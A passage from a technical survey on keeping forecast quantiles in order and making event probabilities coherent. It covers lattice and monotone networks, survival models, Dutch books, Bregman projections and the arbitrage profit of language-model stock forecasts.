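The slope in $\tau$ is a weighted average of $\theta_{01}-\theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11}-\theta_{10}$. If neither difference is negative, the quantiles are in order at every level and every $u$. In an earlier example, demand was evenly spread between 85 and 115 beds on quiet days and between 70 and 130 on busy ones. A lattice with those four numbers as its entries correctly gives a median of 100 on both kinds of day and a 90% quantile of 112 on quiet days and 124 on busy ones. The best parallel lines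 got all four quantiles wrong.

Keeping neighbouring entries in order along the $\tau$ direction also prevents crossing in larger lattices. With enough entries, a lattice can approximate any bounded continuous function. But a lattice with $D$ inputs and $k$ entries along each has $k^D$ parameters, so a lattice alone is impractical when there are many inputs.

Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks*, forecast sunlight at a Norwegian weather station from 246 input features. An LSTM, a network that processes sequences, first condenses the last 96 hours of data, and a set of small lattices then combines the result with the quantile level. During training, a projection algorithm keeps the lattices' entries in order. The largest lattices they considered would still have needed more than six million parameters.

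### Integrating a positive derivative

Brando and colleagues (2022) train a network $h$ with a positive output and treat it as the derivative of the quantile function with respect to the level:

$$Q(x,\tau)=Q(x,\tau_0)+\int_{\tau_0}^{\tau}h(x,u)\,du,\qquad h(x,u)>0.$$

This network cannot produce a negative derivative, which the penalised network from Shen and colleagues (2022) only discourages. If the integral is exact, the quantiles stay in order at every level, and the quantile function can take any smooth increasing shape that $h$ can describe. The spline is the special case in which $h$ is constant on each segment.

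Computers usually approximate these integrals, and the approximation error can make quantiles cross again. Suppose a program estimates the integral from level 0 to each quantile's level by multiplying the length of that interval by $h$ at its midpoint. If $h$ is 5 at level 0.4 and 4 at level 0.45, the program places the 80% quantile $0.8\times5=4$ units above the starting value and the 90% quantile only $0.9\times4=3.6$ units above it. A more accurate integration rule makes crossings rarer. Adding up positive pieces over one grid shared by all levels prevents them, and is equivalent to using the positive gaps of the first design. Training also takes more computation than with a single pass, because each quantile requires several evaluations of $h$.

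*Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (2022) extends the idea to several outcomes at once. It uses the gradient of a convex function, which is the multidimensional counterpart of a rising curve, and doesn't need a list of quantile levels in advance.

### Separating order from the rest of the design

Networks whose design keeps their quantiles in order usually differ from networks without that constraint in other ways too, such as their size or how the quantile levels share parameters. A lower error therefore doesn't establish that enforcing the order helped.

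Shen and colleagues (2025) compared an unconstrained network with several ordered ones on simulated data, using 512 training cases, 19 quantile levels and 100 repetitions. In the "linear" data, the outcome is $2x$ plus heavy-tailed noise. In the "wave" data, the outcome's centre and spread both vary with $x$. The table gives the average absolute distance from the true quantile. The third network, which Zhou and colleagues designed in 2020 for reinforcement learning, takes running totals of positive shares that add up to one, multiplies them by a predicted scale and adds a shift.

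| Network | Linear, 5% | Linear, 50% | Linear, 95% | Wave, 5% | Wave, 50% | Wave, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.363 | 0.078 | 0.346 | 0.284 | 0.228 | 0.301 |
| Lowest quantile plus softplus gaps | 0.604 | 0.085 | 0.298 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.256 |
| Scaled running totals | 0.506 | 0.120 | 0.529 | 0.625 | 0.191 | 0.799 |
| Average plus gaps | 0.296 | 0.085 | 0.296 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.228 |

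The last three networks all keep their quantiles in order, yet at the 5% level on the linear data, the softplus network's error is twice that of the average-plus-gaps network. Design details matter more here than order does. The noise is symmetric, so the two tails should be equally hard to estimate, and they nearly are for the unconstrained network. But the softplus network does much worse at the 5% level, where its anchor is, than in the upper tail.

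A poor starting point may contribute. When the raw increments are near zero, each of the 18 gaps between quantiles is 0.69, so the initial forecast is about 12.5 units wide and lies entirely above the base. The true 5% and 95% quantiles of the linear data are 5.8 apart. Training then has to move the base a long way down.

Averaged over the 19 quantile levels, the average-plus-gaps network had a 4% lower error than the unconstrained network on the linear data and a 21% lower error on the wave data. But it consisted of two networks, one for the average and one for the gaps, each as wide and deep as the networks it was compared with. The comparison did not include an unconstrained network with sorted forecasts, so the improvement could have come from keeping the quantiles in order or from the extra capacity. A ReLU version of the network also beat the scaled-totals design in most of the six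 Atari games tested, but both designs keep their quantiles in order, so that result doesn't show whether ordering helps.

Decke and colleagues trained four kinds of small network on nine simulated datasets with 200 training cases each: an unconstrained network, the same network with its forecasts sorted afterwards, a network trained with a sorting layer, and Cannon's monotone network. Cannon's had the largest error against the true quantiles on eight of the nine datasets and the worst coverage on all nine. The other three were nearly indistinguishable. Sorting the unconstrained forecasts made no noticeable difference, presumably because they hardly crossed. Preventing crossings could therefore bring little benefit, and the poor result for Cannon's network reflects a drawback of its architecture or its training. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers ran that network with an existing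 R package and the others with their own Python code.

In a second test, on the design of bent pipes, the network with the sorting layer reached a target validation loss in a median of 64 passes through the data, compared with 75 without it. Part of this difference arises because sorting a crossed forecast lowers its loss without further training.

Erdmann and colleagues kept the same LSTM design and changed only the part that turns its output into quantiles. They forecast 36 hours ahead at 11 quantile levels and trained each version five times. Coverage error is the average difference, in percentage points, between the intervals' stated and actual coverage, ignoring sign.

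| Output model | Pinball-based score | Error of the median | Coverage error | Seconds per forecast | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, level as input | 27.7 | 42.6 | 7.5 | 0.010 | 346,058 |
| Unconstrained, 11 fixed levels | 30.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 0.011 | 375,692 |
| Scalable monotonic network | 29.3 | 47.5 | 7.9 | 0.059 | 448,228 |
| Lattice | 29.2 | 43.3 | 6.1 | 2.604 | 931,375 |

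On the median, the lattice matched the unconstrained network that takes the quantile level as an input. Its coverage was slightly better, though the network with 11 fixed levels did better still with no ordering constraint. The lattice was also about 260 times slower than the network that takes the level as an input.

The pinball-based score deserves less trust. Two linear output layers with coverage errors of 17 and 19 points had the best scores, 24.4 and 25.9. Erdmann and colleagues explain that the loss can favour quantiles bunched around the median. But the expected pinball loss is lowest at the true quantiles, so such narrow forecasts should not score that much better.

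The quantiles from the unconstrained network that takes the level as an input crossed in only 3.1% of cases on average, so sorting them would have put them in order with almost no extra work. These results show that a lattice need not be less accurate, but they are a weak reason to prefer one.

### Predicting survival times

Ordered quantiles are useful in medicine, where a doctor may want to know both how soon a patient could deteriorate and how long the patient could plausibly live. Huang and colleagues built a model that constructs the quantiles of log survival time from a base value and softplus gaps. Converting back to days or months keeps the order, and each quantile is then exactly $1+e^{s_j}$ times the one before it, where $s_j$ is the raw increment. For example, a raw increment of −3 puts the 90% quantile of survival time only about 5% above the 75% quantile.

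For many patients, follow-up ends before the event. The training loss therefore uses only observed events and gives more weight to those that follow-up was likely to miss:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i}{N\,\hat G(Y_i^-)}\,\rho_{\tau_k}\big(\log Y_i,\,f_k(x_i)\big).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 if the event was observed and 0 otherwise, and $\hat G(Y_i^-)$ is the estimated probability that follow-up lasts until time $Y_i$. If half of all patients are still in the study after five years, a death at that point counts double.

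The table compares their most consistent version, which combines a Transformer with layers of learned curves, to DeepQuantreg and CQRNN. DeepQuantreg uses separate networks, while CQRNN, an earlier method, trains all the levels together with no ordering constraint. Losses and coverage are averages over 25 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Loss, separate | Loss, joint but unordered | Loss, ordered | Coverage of 80% interval, separate | Coverage of 80% interval, ordered |
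|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBSG | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.199 | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| GBSG-500 | 0.220 | 0.248 | 0.206 | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| METABRIC | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.215 | 75.9% | 78.4% |
| SUPPORT | 0.492 | 0.576 | 0.486 | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| NKI70 | 0.305 | 0.291 | 0.251 | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| FLCHAIN | 0.287 | 0.412 | 0.279 | 80.2% | 79.5% |

The ordered model had the lowest loss of the three on every dataset. Its loss was 1% to 3% lower than that of separate networks on the two largest datasets and 18% lower on NKI70, the smallest. Coverage was roughly tied. According to the paper's abstract, the ordered model had better coverage on all six datasets, but in the paper's results DeepQuantreg was closest to 80% on three of them.

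The lower loss doesn't isolate the benefit of estimating all the levels jointly, as Huang and colleagues say it does, because their model also replaces DeepQuantreg's simple two-layer networks with a far more elaborate network. CQRNN also estimates the levels jointly, and it did worse than DeepQuantreg on five of the six datasets.

The direct effect of putting the quantiles in order must be small on SUPPORT, where only 2.4% of patients had a crossing under DeepQuantreg. The swap formula implies that sorting a crossed pair with levels at most 0.25 apart lowers the average loss over five levels by at most 0.05 times the size of the crossing. If each affected patient had one crossed pair, and ignoring the weights, the crossings would have to average $0.006/(0.024\times0.05)=5$ on the log scale to explain the improvement of 0.006. The survival time predicted at the lower quantile level would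 then be about 150 times the one predicted at the higher level.

Most of the gain must therefore come from the network itself, from joint training, or from the ordered form making training more stable. Testing the same Transformer with unrestricted outputs, sorted afterwards, would help to tell these explanations apart, but the study's 13 methods do not include it.

Simulation results were similar. The best of the three ordered versions beat DeepQuantreg in 26 of 27 settings, although picking the best of three favors the ordered versions. In eight of the nine settings where the noise followed a bell curve, random survival forests, a method based on decision trees, had the lowest loss by a small margin.

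The forecasts contain information that a single risk score would leave out. Two breast-cancer patients in METABRIC had similar predicted median survival times (103 and 119 months), but their 80% intervals were 151 and 268 months wide. Patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours had predicted survival times that were longer than other patients' by 22 to 26 months at the 10% level and by 47 to 80 months at the 90% level. The forecasts were still biased, even though their quantiles were in order. When Huang and colleagues used one of the ordered models to project the number of deaths in METABRIC, it overestimated the total by 18% to 21%. They attribute this to the training loss, which does not account for patients with incomplete follow-up still being alive when it ended.

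### Adjustments after the network

The guarantee covers the network's own output, and later processing can undo it. Averaging the forecasts of several ordered models preserves the order if each model has the same non-negative weight at every level, because an average of non-negative gaps is non-negative. Taking the median of the models' forecasts at each level also preserves the order. Weights that vary with the level can make the quantiles cross. Suppose one model predicts 100 and 110 beds at the 75% and 90% levels and another predicts 130 and 140. Using the second model at 75% and the first at 90% gives 130 beds at the 75% level and 110 at the 90% level.

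Applying the same increasing function to every quantile, such as adding a fixed number, keeps the quantiles in order. Cutting off negative predictions at zero can create ties but not crossings. A network that takes the quantile level as an input needs the same weights at every level to rule out crossings. Some methods measure uncertainty by switching off random neurons during prediction, and with such a network they must switch off the same neurons for all levels.

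When the guarantee is lost, recalibration is usually the cause. If too many held-out outcomes exceed the 75% quantile, a modeller may raise that quantile by 6 beds but the 90% quantile by only 1. The two then cross wherever the original gap was less than 5 beds. The frequent crossings that Ding and colleagues found arose in this way. Collapsed gaps are the most vulnerable, since a gap of 0.049 reverses if the lower quantile rises by just 0.05 more than the upper one. Anyone who adjusts the quantiles one at a time therefore has to sort them afterwards, even if the network itself cannot produce crossings.

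## Coherence among the probabilities of related events

Sorting can repair a list of quantiles because the only rule quantiles must obey is that they never fall as the level rises. The probabilities of related events can break other rules in ways that sorting can't fix, as in the earlier weather forecast of 70% for "warm", 60% for "rainy" and 20% for "warm and rainy". Repairing such a forecast first requires knowing which lists of probabilities the logic of the events allows.

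### Atoms and the coherent set

Atoms are the most specific outcomes that a list of events can distinguish. The three weather events, "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", give four atoms: warm and rainy, warm and dry, cold and rainy, and cold and dry. Each atom has a truth pattern, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that does not. With the events in the order listed, the four patterns are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The other four combinations, such as (0,1,1), are logically impossible.

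The probability of an event is the total probability of its atoms. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in atom $j$ and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gives the atoms probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ must then give event $i$ the probability

$$p_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}M_{ij}\,\pi_j.$$

A list of probabilities is therefore coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the truth patterns, with the atoms' probabilities as weights. Geometrically, the set of coherent lists is the convex hull of the truth patterns.

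For the weather events, the convex hull is a tetrahedron. Hess and Levine derive one rule from each of its four faces. "Warm and rainy" cannot have a negative probability, it cannot be likelier than "warm", it cannot be likelier than "rainy", and

$$P(\text{warm})+P(\text{rainy})-P(\text{warm and rainy})\le 1.$$

The forecast breaks only the last rule, since $0.7+0.6-0.2=1.1$.

### De Finetti's betting criterion

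In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti characterised coherence through bets. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) presents his criterion as a game between a bookmaker, Alice, and a bettor, Bob. For each event, Alice states a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Bob then buys or sells any number of tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a combination of trades that makes a profit for Bob in every atom. De Finetti proved that Bob can find one exactly when Alice's prices are incoherent.

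If Alice sets her prices to the weather forecast's probabilities, Bob sells her one ticket on "warm" and one on "rainy", and buys one from her on "warm and rainy". He receives a net $0.7+0.6-0.2=1.1$. On a day that is only warm or only rainy, he owes 1. On a warm and rainy day he owes 2 but collects 1, and on a cold and dry day he owes nothing. He never owes more than 1 on balance, so he makes at least 0.1.

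If the prices come from a probability distribution, every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination can make a profit in every atom, which proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, suppose the prices lie outside the coherent set. Because the set is convex, a flat surface separates it from the prices, and Bob can use the surface's coefficients to decide how many tickets to trade. In the example, his trades have the same signs and sizes as the coefficients in the rule that the forecast broke.

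### A forecast that scores better in every outcome

De Finetti also showed that incoherence is costly without any betting. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, recount, he proved that the forecasts that avoid a sure betting loss are also the ones that no rival can beat on total Brier score in every outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended this result from the Brier score to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. Their theorem has two parts, where the penalty is the sum of the scores over all the events:

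- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower penalty in every outcome.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome.

In their example, an event $E$ lies inside a larger event $F$, as "at most 118 beds" lies inside "at most 130 beds". A forecaster gives $E$ a probability of 0.95 and $F$ only 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast in squared distance gives both events 0.75. The table shows Brier penalties for these two forecasts and two other coherent ones.

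| Forecast for E and F | Both happen | Only F happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.55 | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| Nearest coherent: 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Another coherent forecast: 0.60, 0.90 | 0.170 | 0.370 | 1.170 |
| Sorted: 0.55, 0.95 | 0.205 | 0.305 | 1.205 |

The nearest coherent forecast lowers the penalty by 0.08, 0.48 and 0.08 in the three possible outcomes. Its guaranteed gain is 0.08, which equals its squared distance from the original forecast, $0.2^2+0.2^2$. The rival forecast that Predd and colleagues use, 0.60 and 0.90, also lowers the penalty in every outcome, but its guaranteed gain is only 0.035. Sorting the two probabilities lowers the penalty only if $F$ happens without $E$. But sorting a crossed pair of quantiles lowers the pinball loss by the same amount whatever happens.

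No forecast can guarantee a gain of more than 0.08. Suppose that both events happen with probability 75% and neither happens with probability 25%. Then the true probability of each event is 0.75, and because the Brier score is proper, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than 0.75 for both events. That forecast gains 0.08 in both possible outcomes. If another forecast gained more in both, it would have a lower expected penalty, which is impossible.

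As with repaired quantiles, the correction lowers the total penalty, but the penalty for a single event can rise. If both events happen, the penalty for $E$ rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625, while the penalty for $F$ falls from 0.2025 to 0.0625. A coherent forecast can also score worse than an incoherent one, as in the earlier example of a forecast of exactly 10,000 beds.

### The proof by projection

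The proof by Predd and colleagues shows that each proper scoring rule measures a kind of distance from the forecast to the outcome. For a single event, let $s(1,x)$ be the penalty on a forecast of $x$ if the event happens and $s(0,x)$ the penalty if it does not. Define

$$\varphi(x)=-x\,s(1,x)-(1-x)\,s(0,x).$$

This is minus the expected penalty of a forecaster who believes $x$ and reports it. Since the rule is strictly proper, $\varphi$ is strictly convex, and with $i=1$ if the event happens and $i=0$ if it does not, the penalty is

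$$s(i,x)=-\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)(i-x).$$

The Bregman divergence $d(y,x)$ is the height of $\varphi$ at $y$ above its tangent line at $x$:

$$d(y,x)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)(y-x).$$

The divergence $d(y,x)$ is zero when $y=x$ and positive otherwise. Combining the last two formulas gives $s(i,x)=d(i,x)-\varphi(i)$. Since $\varphi(i)$ doesn't depend on the forecast, two forecasts' penalties differ by the same amount as their divergences from the outcome. For the Brier score, $\varphi(x)=x^2-x$ and the divergence is $(y-x)^2$. For the logarithmic score, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $y\log\frac{y}{x}+(1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-x}$.

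For several events, let $D(y,x)$ be the sum of the divergences over the events and $\Phi$ the sum of the functions $\varphi$. The Bregman projection of an incoherent forecast $f$ is the coherent list $\pi$ with the smallest $D(\pi,f)$. It satisfies a version of Pythagoras's theorem for every coherent list $y$:

$$D(y,f)\ \ge\ D(y,\pi)+D(\pi,f).$$

To see why, take a small step from $\pi$ towards $y$. The coherent set is convex, so the step stays inside it, and the divergence from $f$ cannot fall because $\pi$ already has the smallest value. The slope in that direction is therefore not negative:

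$$\big(\nabla\Phi(\pi)-\nabla\Phi(f)\big)\cdot(y-\pi)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Writing out the three divergences shows that the left-hand side equals $D(y,f)-D(y,\pi)-D(\pi,f)$, which proves the inequality. For squared distance, the inequality means that the triangle with vertices $f$, $\pi$ and $y$ has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $\pi$.

Every truth pattern is itself a coherent list, so one can put the pattern $v$ of the actual outcome in place of $y$. The penalty then falls by

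$$D(v,f)-D(v,\pi)\ \ge\ D(\pi,f)\ >\ 0,$$

whatever the outcome. In the example, the patterns (1,1) and (0,0) lie on a straight line through the projection and at right angles to the move, so the gain there is exactly 0.08. The pattern (0,1) lies off that line, and the gain is larger.

The second part of the theorem follows from propriety. A coherent forecast comes from some probability distribution, and under that distribution it has a strictly lower expected penalty than any other forecast. If another forecast had a penalty at least as low in every outcome, its expected penalty would also be at least as low, which is a contradiction.

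If $y$ is the list of true probabilities, the same inequality implies that projection brings the forecast closer to the truth by at least $D(\pi,f)$. For squared distance and ordered lists, this result gives the earlier guarantee for isotonic projection.

### How far the theorem extends

A forecaster may care more about some events than others. Predd and colleagues show that the theorem still holds with a different proper scoring rule for each event, if the projection uses the matching divergences. For example, if errors on $F$ count three times as much as errors on $E$, the weighted projection of forecasts of 0.95 for $E$ and 0.55 for $F$ is 0.65 for both events, which is closer to the original forecast for $F$.

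The theorem covers the logarithmic score, though this score needs extra care because it becomes infinite when an event forecast at zero probability happens. For a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a coherent alternative forecast still does at least as well in every outcome, but it may not do better. A rule that gives every forecast a penalty of zero is an extreme example.

Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scores. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) proves that a condition weaker than continuity is sufficient and cannot be weakened further. A companion paper, *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021), extends the theorem to scores that are not sums over events.

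The theorem has been influential in philosophy, where it supports the claim that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, shows that the theorem's second part can fail when the list of events is infinite. Let $n$ be an unknown whole number, and give the event "$n$ is at least $N$" a probability of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for every $N$ from zero upwards. These probabilities are coherent, but their total Brier penalty is infinite whatever $n$ is, because the squares $1/(N+1)$ have an infinite sum. A forecaster who is certain that $n=3$ always has a finite penalty, and so always does better. A model that reports finitely many probabilities does not have this problem.

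### Arbitrage profit

The projection distance measures how incoherent a forecast is, and so does the bettor's profit. Bob can double his profit by doubling his bets, so the measure needs a limit on the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define arbitrage profit as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of one unit. If $b_i$ is the number of tickets he buys on event $i$, with a negative number for tickets he sells, the problem is

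$$\max_{b,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\ \ge\ t\ \text{ for every atom } j,\qquad \sum_i|b_i|\le 1.$$

Each of the first constraints requires the bettor to make at least $t$ in a particular atom. Splitting $b_i$ into tickets bought and tickets sold turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when the list of atoms is short.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate it with three probabilities that a language model gave for a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. The model put 0.4000 on a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 on a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 on a return from −1 to 1. The first two ranges are disjoint and make up the third, so their probabilities ought to add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. His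 tickets cancel out in every outcome, and he keeps the difference in price:

$$\tfrac13\,(0.8167-0.4000-0.3833)\approx 0.0111.$$

The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest possible value of the largest change that makes the forecast coherent. In the example, raising each of the narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the numbers add up, and no repair can keep all three changes smaller than that. In general,

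$$\text{arbitrage profit}=\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j-p_i\Big|,$$

where the minimum runs over all probability distributions on the atoms.

To prove this, Andrews and Sarkar let an opponent choose the outcome after seeing the bets. The opponent gains nothing by choosing a distribution over atoms instead of a single atom, because the bettor's average profit is never below his lowest profit. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose the distribution first. The bettor then knows the probability of every event and puts his whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability. His average profit equals that gap, so the opponent chooses the distribution that minimizes the largest gap.

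The arbitrage profit is useful even when nobody is betting. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the reported probabilities must differ from the truth by at least the arbitrage profit. For the forecast of 0.95 and 0.55, the arbitrage profit is 0.2, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong by at least 20 percentage points. The errors can still be large when the profit is small.

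Adding events to the list never lowers the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets. Comparing two models therefore requires the same list of events for both, and a profit of zero on a short list does not rule out incoherence on a longer one.

In some prediction markets, the projection distance is an amount of money. An automated market maker always offers to trade and raises the price of an event as people buy it, which limits a bettor's profit without capping his stake. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) show in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* that his largest guaranteed profit equals the Bregman divergence from the current prices to the coherent set. He earns it by trading until the prices reach their projection onto that set. For example, if the market maker is based on the logarithmic score, the divergence is KL.

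### Too many atoms

The number of atoms depends on how the events are related. A list of $n$ different thresholds, such as "at most 118 beds" and "at most 130 beds", has only $n+1$ atoms. If $n$ events can happen in any combination, there are $2^n$ atoms, which is more than a billion for 30 events. According to Hess and Levine, computing a projection to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes time on the order of $nN\log(N/\varepsilon)$ for $N$ atoms. This method therefore soon becomes impractical for long lists of loosely related events.

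Even deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete when the events are logical formulas, so no known method solves every case efficiently. However, Finger notes that a coherent list of $k$ probabilities always matches some distribution that gives positive probability to at most $k+1$ atoms. Software can therefore start with a few atoms and use a logic solver to look for another that would bring the probabilities closer to a match. It stops when the match is exact or when no atom would help.

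Kroer and colleagues used a similar idea to compute projections for a basketball tournament with 64 teams, 63 games and $2^{63}$ possible outcomes. They wrote the logic as a set of constraints on zeros and ones. One constraint says that Duke and Cornell cannot both win five or more games, because they would meet in the fifth round. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a small set of possible truth patterns.
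2. Find the weighted average of these patterns with the smallest divergence from the current prices.
3. Ask an integer-programming solver for the possible pattern that lies in the most promising direction for reducing the divergence further.
4. Add that pattern to the set and repeat steps 2 to 4 until little improvement remains.

They tested it by replaying 63,689 bets from Yahoo's market on the 2010 American college championship. The algorithm first completed a projection within its 30-minute limit after 45 of the 63 games were over, when far fewer outcomes remained possible. They compared the market with one that enforced only simpler constraints. From the first successful projection onwards, the median improvement in the average log score was 38% over all the market's variables and 9% over the combinations that people had bet on.

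These percentages probably overstate the practical benefit. The averages include settled questions, which have a perfect score of zero, so late in the tournament a small absolute improvement can be a large percentage. Over the whole tournament, the median improvements were 3.3% and 2.2%. The theorem guarantees that an exact projection improves the total log score at the moment it is made, so the more informative result is how late in the tournament projection became feasible.

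### Which probability moves

Different distances can lead to very different corrections. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99. These add up to 1.69, so at least one must be lowered. The table compares the projection in squared distance with two projections from Hess and Levine, one using KL divergence and the other using KL divergence with the two forecasts swapped.

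| Original probability | Squared distance | KL divergence | Reversed KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.695 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

Minimizing squared distance subtracts the same amount from each probability until one of them reaches zero. Minimizing KL divergence divides all the odds by the same factor, here about 13. The third event starts with odds of 99 to 1, so it keeps most of its probability, while the second falls from 0.60 to 0.11. Using KL divergence in effect means assuming that a forecaster who gives a probability near 0 or 1 has strong evidence, which would be a poor assumption for an overconfident model.

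Projection is guaranteed to give a better score only if its distance matches the scoring rule. If the first event happens, the original forecast has a logarithmic penalty of 7.8, but projecting it in squared distance makes the penalty infinite because the new forecast gives that event zero probability. A forecaster who expects logarithmic scoring should therefore project with KL divergence. Hess and Levine recommend the reversed KL divergence for combining independent sources. If each source reports how often an event happened in its own trials, and each term is weighted by the number of trials, this projection is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

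The repair also depends on which events are listed. Suppose the forecaster who gave $E$ 0.95 and $F$ 0.55 also gives "not $F$" 0.45. This adds no information, but it makes any change to $F$ count twice, so the squared-distance projection moves from 0.75 to about 0.68 for both $E$ and $F$. An analyst can avoid this by removing redundant events or by choosing weights that reflect each number's reliability.

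All these repairs assume that the logic is right. Finger gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease requires at least two of three genes, and whose data show each gene in 60% of patients. If the doctor is right, patients have at least two of the genes on average, but the data imply an average of 1.8. A projection that treats the doctor's belief as certain would raise each frequency to 66.7%. If the belief is wrong and the data are right, this repair makes all three frequencies wrong.

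## Coherence of language-model forecasts

Language models can forecast almost any event a user can describe, and most users ask about one event at a time. If one person asks for the probability that a share will rise tomorrow, and another asks for the probability that it will not, the model answers the second question without access to its first answer. The two probabilities can add up to 90% or 120%, and neither user would notice.

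### Why separate answers need not agree

In a new session, a model's answer depends only on its weights, the prompt and some random sampling. Because every session uses the same weights, answers to related questions tend to be similar, but no step compares them. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that estimates from separate prompts should still fit a single probability distribution, because they all concern the same possible states of the world.

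Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the usual training objectives score each prompt and its output in isolation. These objectives don't penalise an imperfect model for contradicting itself, although a model that had learned the true probability of every event would be coherent, just as a distribution's true quantiles never cross.

A language model can fit its training text perfectly and still give contradictory probabilities, as Dragonevskiy (2026) shows in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. Suppose that half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and that 60% of those who assert it write formally, while 60% of those who deny it write informally. A model that fits this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 60% after formal text and 40% after informal text. If the model does the same with users' questions, a bettor can buy a ticket on the claim at 0.40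 by asking informally, sell one at 0.60 by asking formally, and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities are right for predicting text, because style is evidence about what the author will say. But the style of a user's question is not evidence about whether the claim is true, and training on more text of the same kind would not remove the contradiction.

When a model has little information about a claim, including the claim in the prompt can also raise the model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. In their example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another session, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

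### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar, whose arbitrage profit the previous section defined, measured how much such answers contradict each other. They drew 100 stock-days, each one share on one date, from the last months of 2025. The prompt listed the share's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and left out the company's name. They split the possible values of the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 16 events, or 14 without the impossible and certain ones. They asked the model about each of the 14 events in a separate session.

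Across 15 models, the mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, so on a typical stock-day at least one of the Mistral model's 14 probabilities was wrong by about 20 percentage points. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Even GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

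Accuracy varied far less, with mean Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in arbitrage profit and only 32 in Brier score. The models' accuracy was probably similar mainly because next-day returns are so hard to predict that a forecaster can do little better than state how often each range occurs. If the scaled returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who always gave the curve's frequencies would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the models' range.

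The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models' training data may have included the sample period. A model that had memorised the outcomes would have a lower profit and a lower Brier score, which could account for part of the correlation. Memorisation can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, because OpenAI released it before the period began.

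Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for the rest of their experiments. In one, they kept the number of events at eight and changed only how closely the events were related. In the linked sets, some of the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events, so the model's forecasts had to satisfy an extra equation. Linking raised the mean profit by 0.00097 for events about two shares and by 0.0021 for events on two days. The second increase is as large as the whole profit in the original experiment.

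Irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less coherent, by a factor of about ten in the worst case. A user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a statement of optimism were the most harmful, but a remark about having had coffee that morning also had a significant effect. Because the same remark accompanied every question, the gut feeling could pull the probabilities of both an event and its complement towards 70%, and so their sum towards 140%.

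Adding relevant information to the prompt did not reliably raise profit. Profit fell when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose sharply when the model was told to do the counting itself. Including a news headline about the company also raised profit. Averaging five answers to each question helped only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

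The method doesn't require known outcomes, so it also works for questions that nobody can grade yet. For forecasts of daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the mean profit for next-day forecasts.

### Asking all the questions at once

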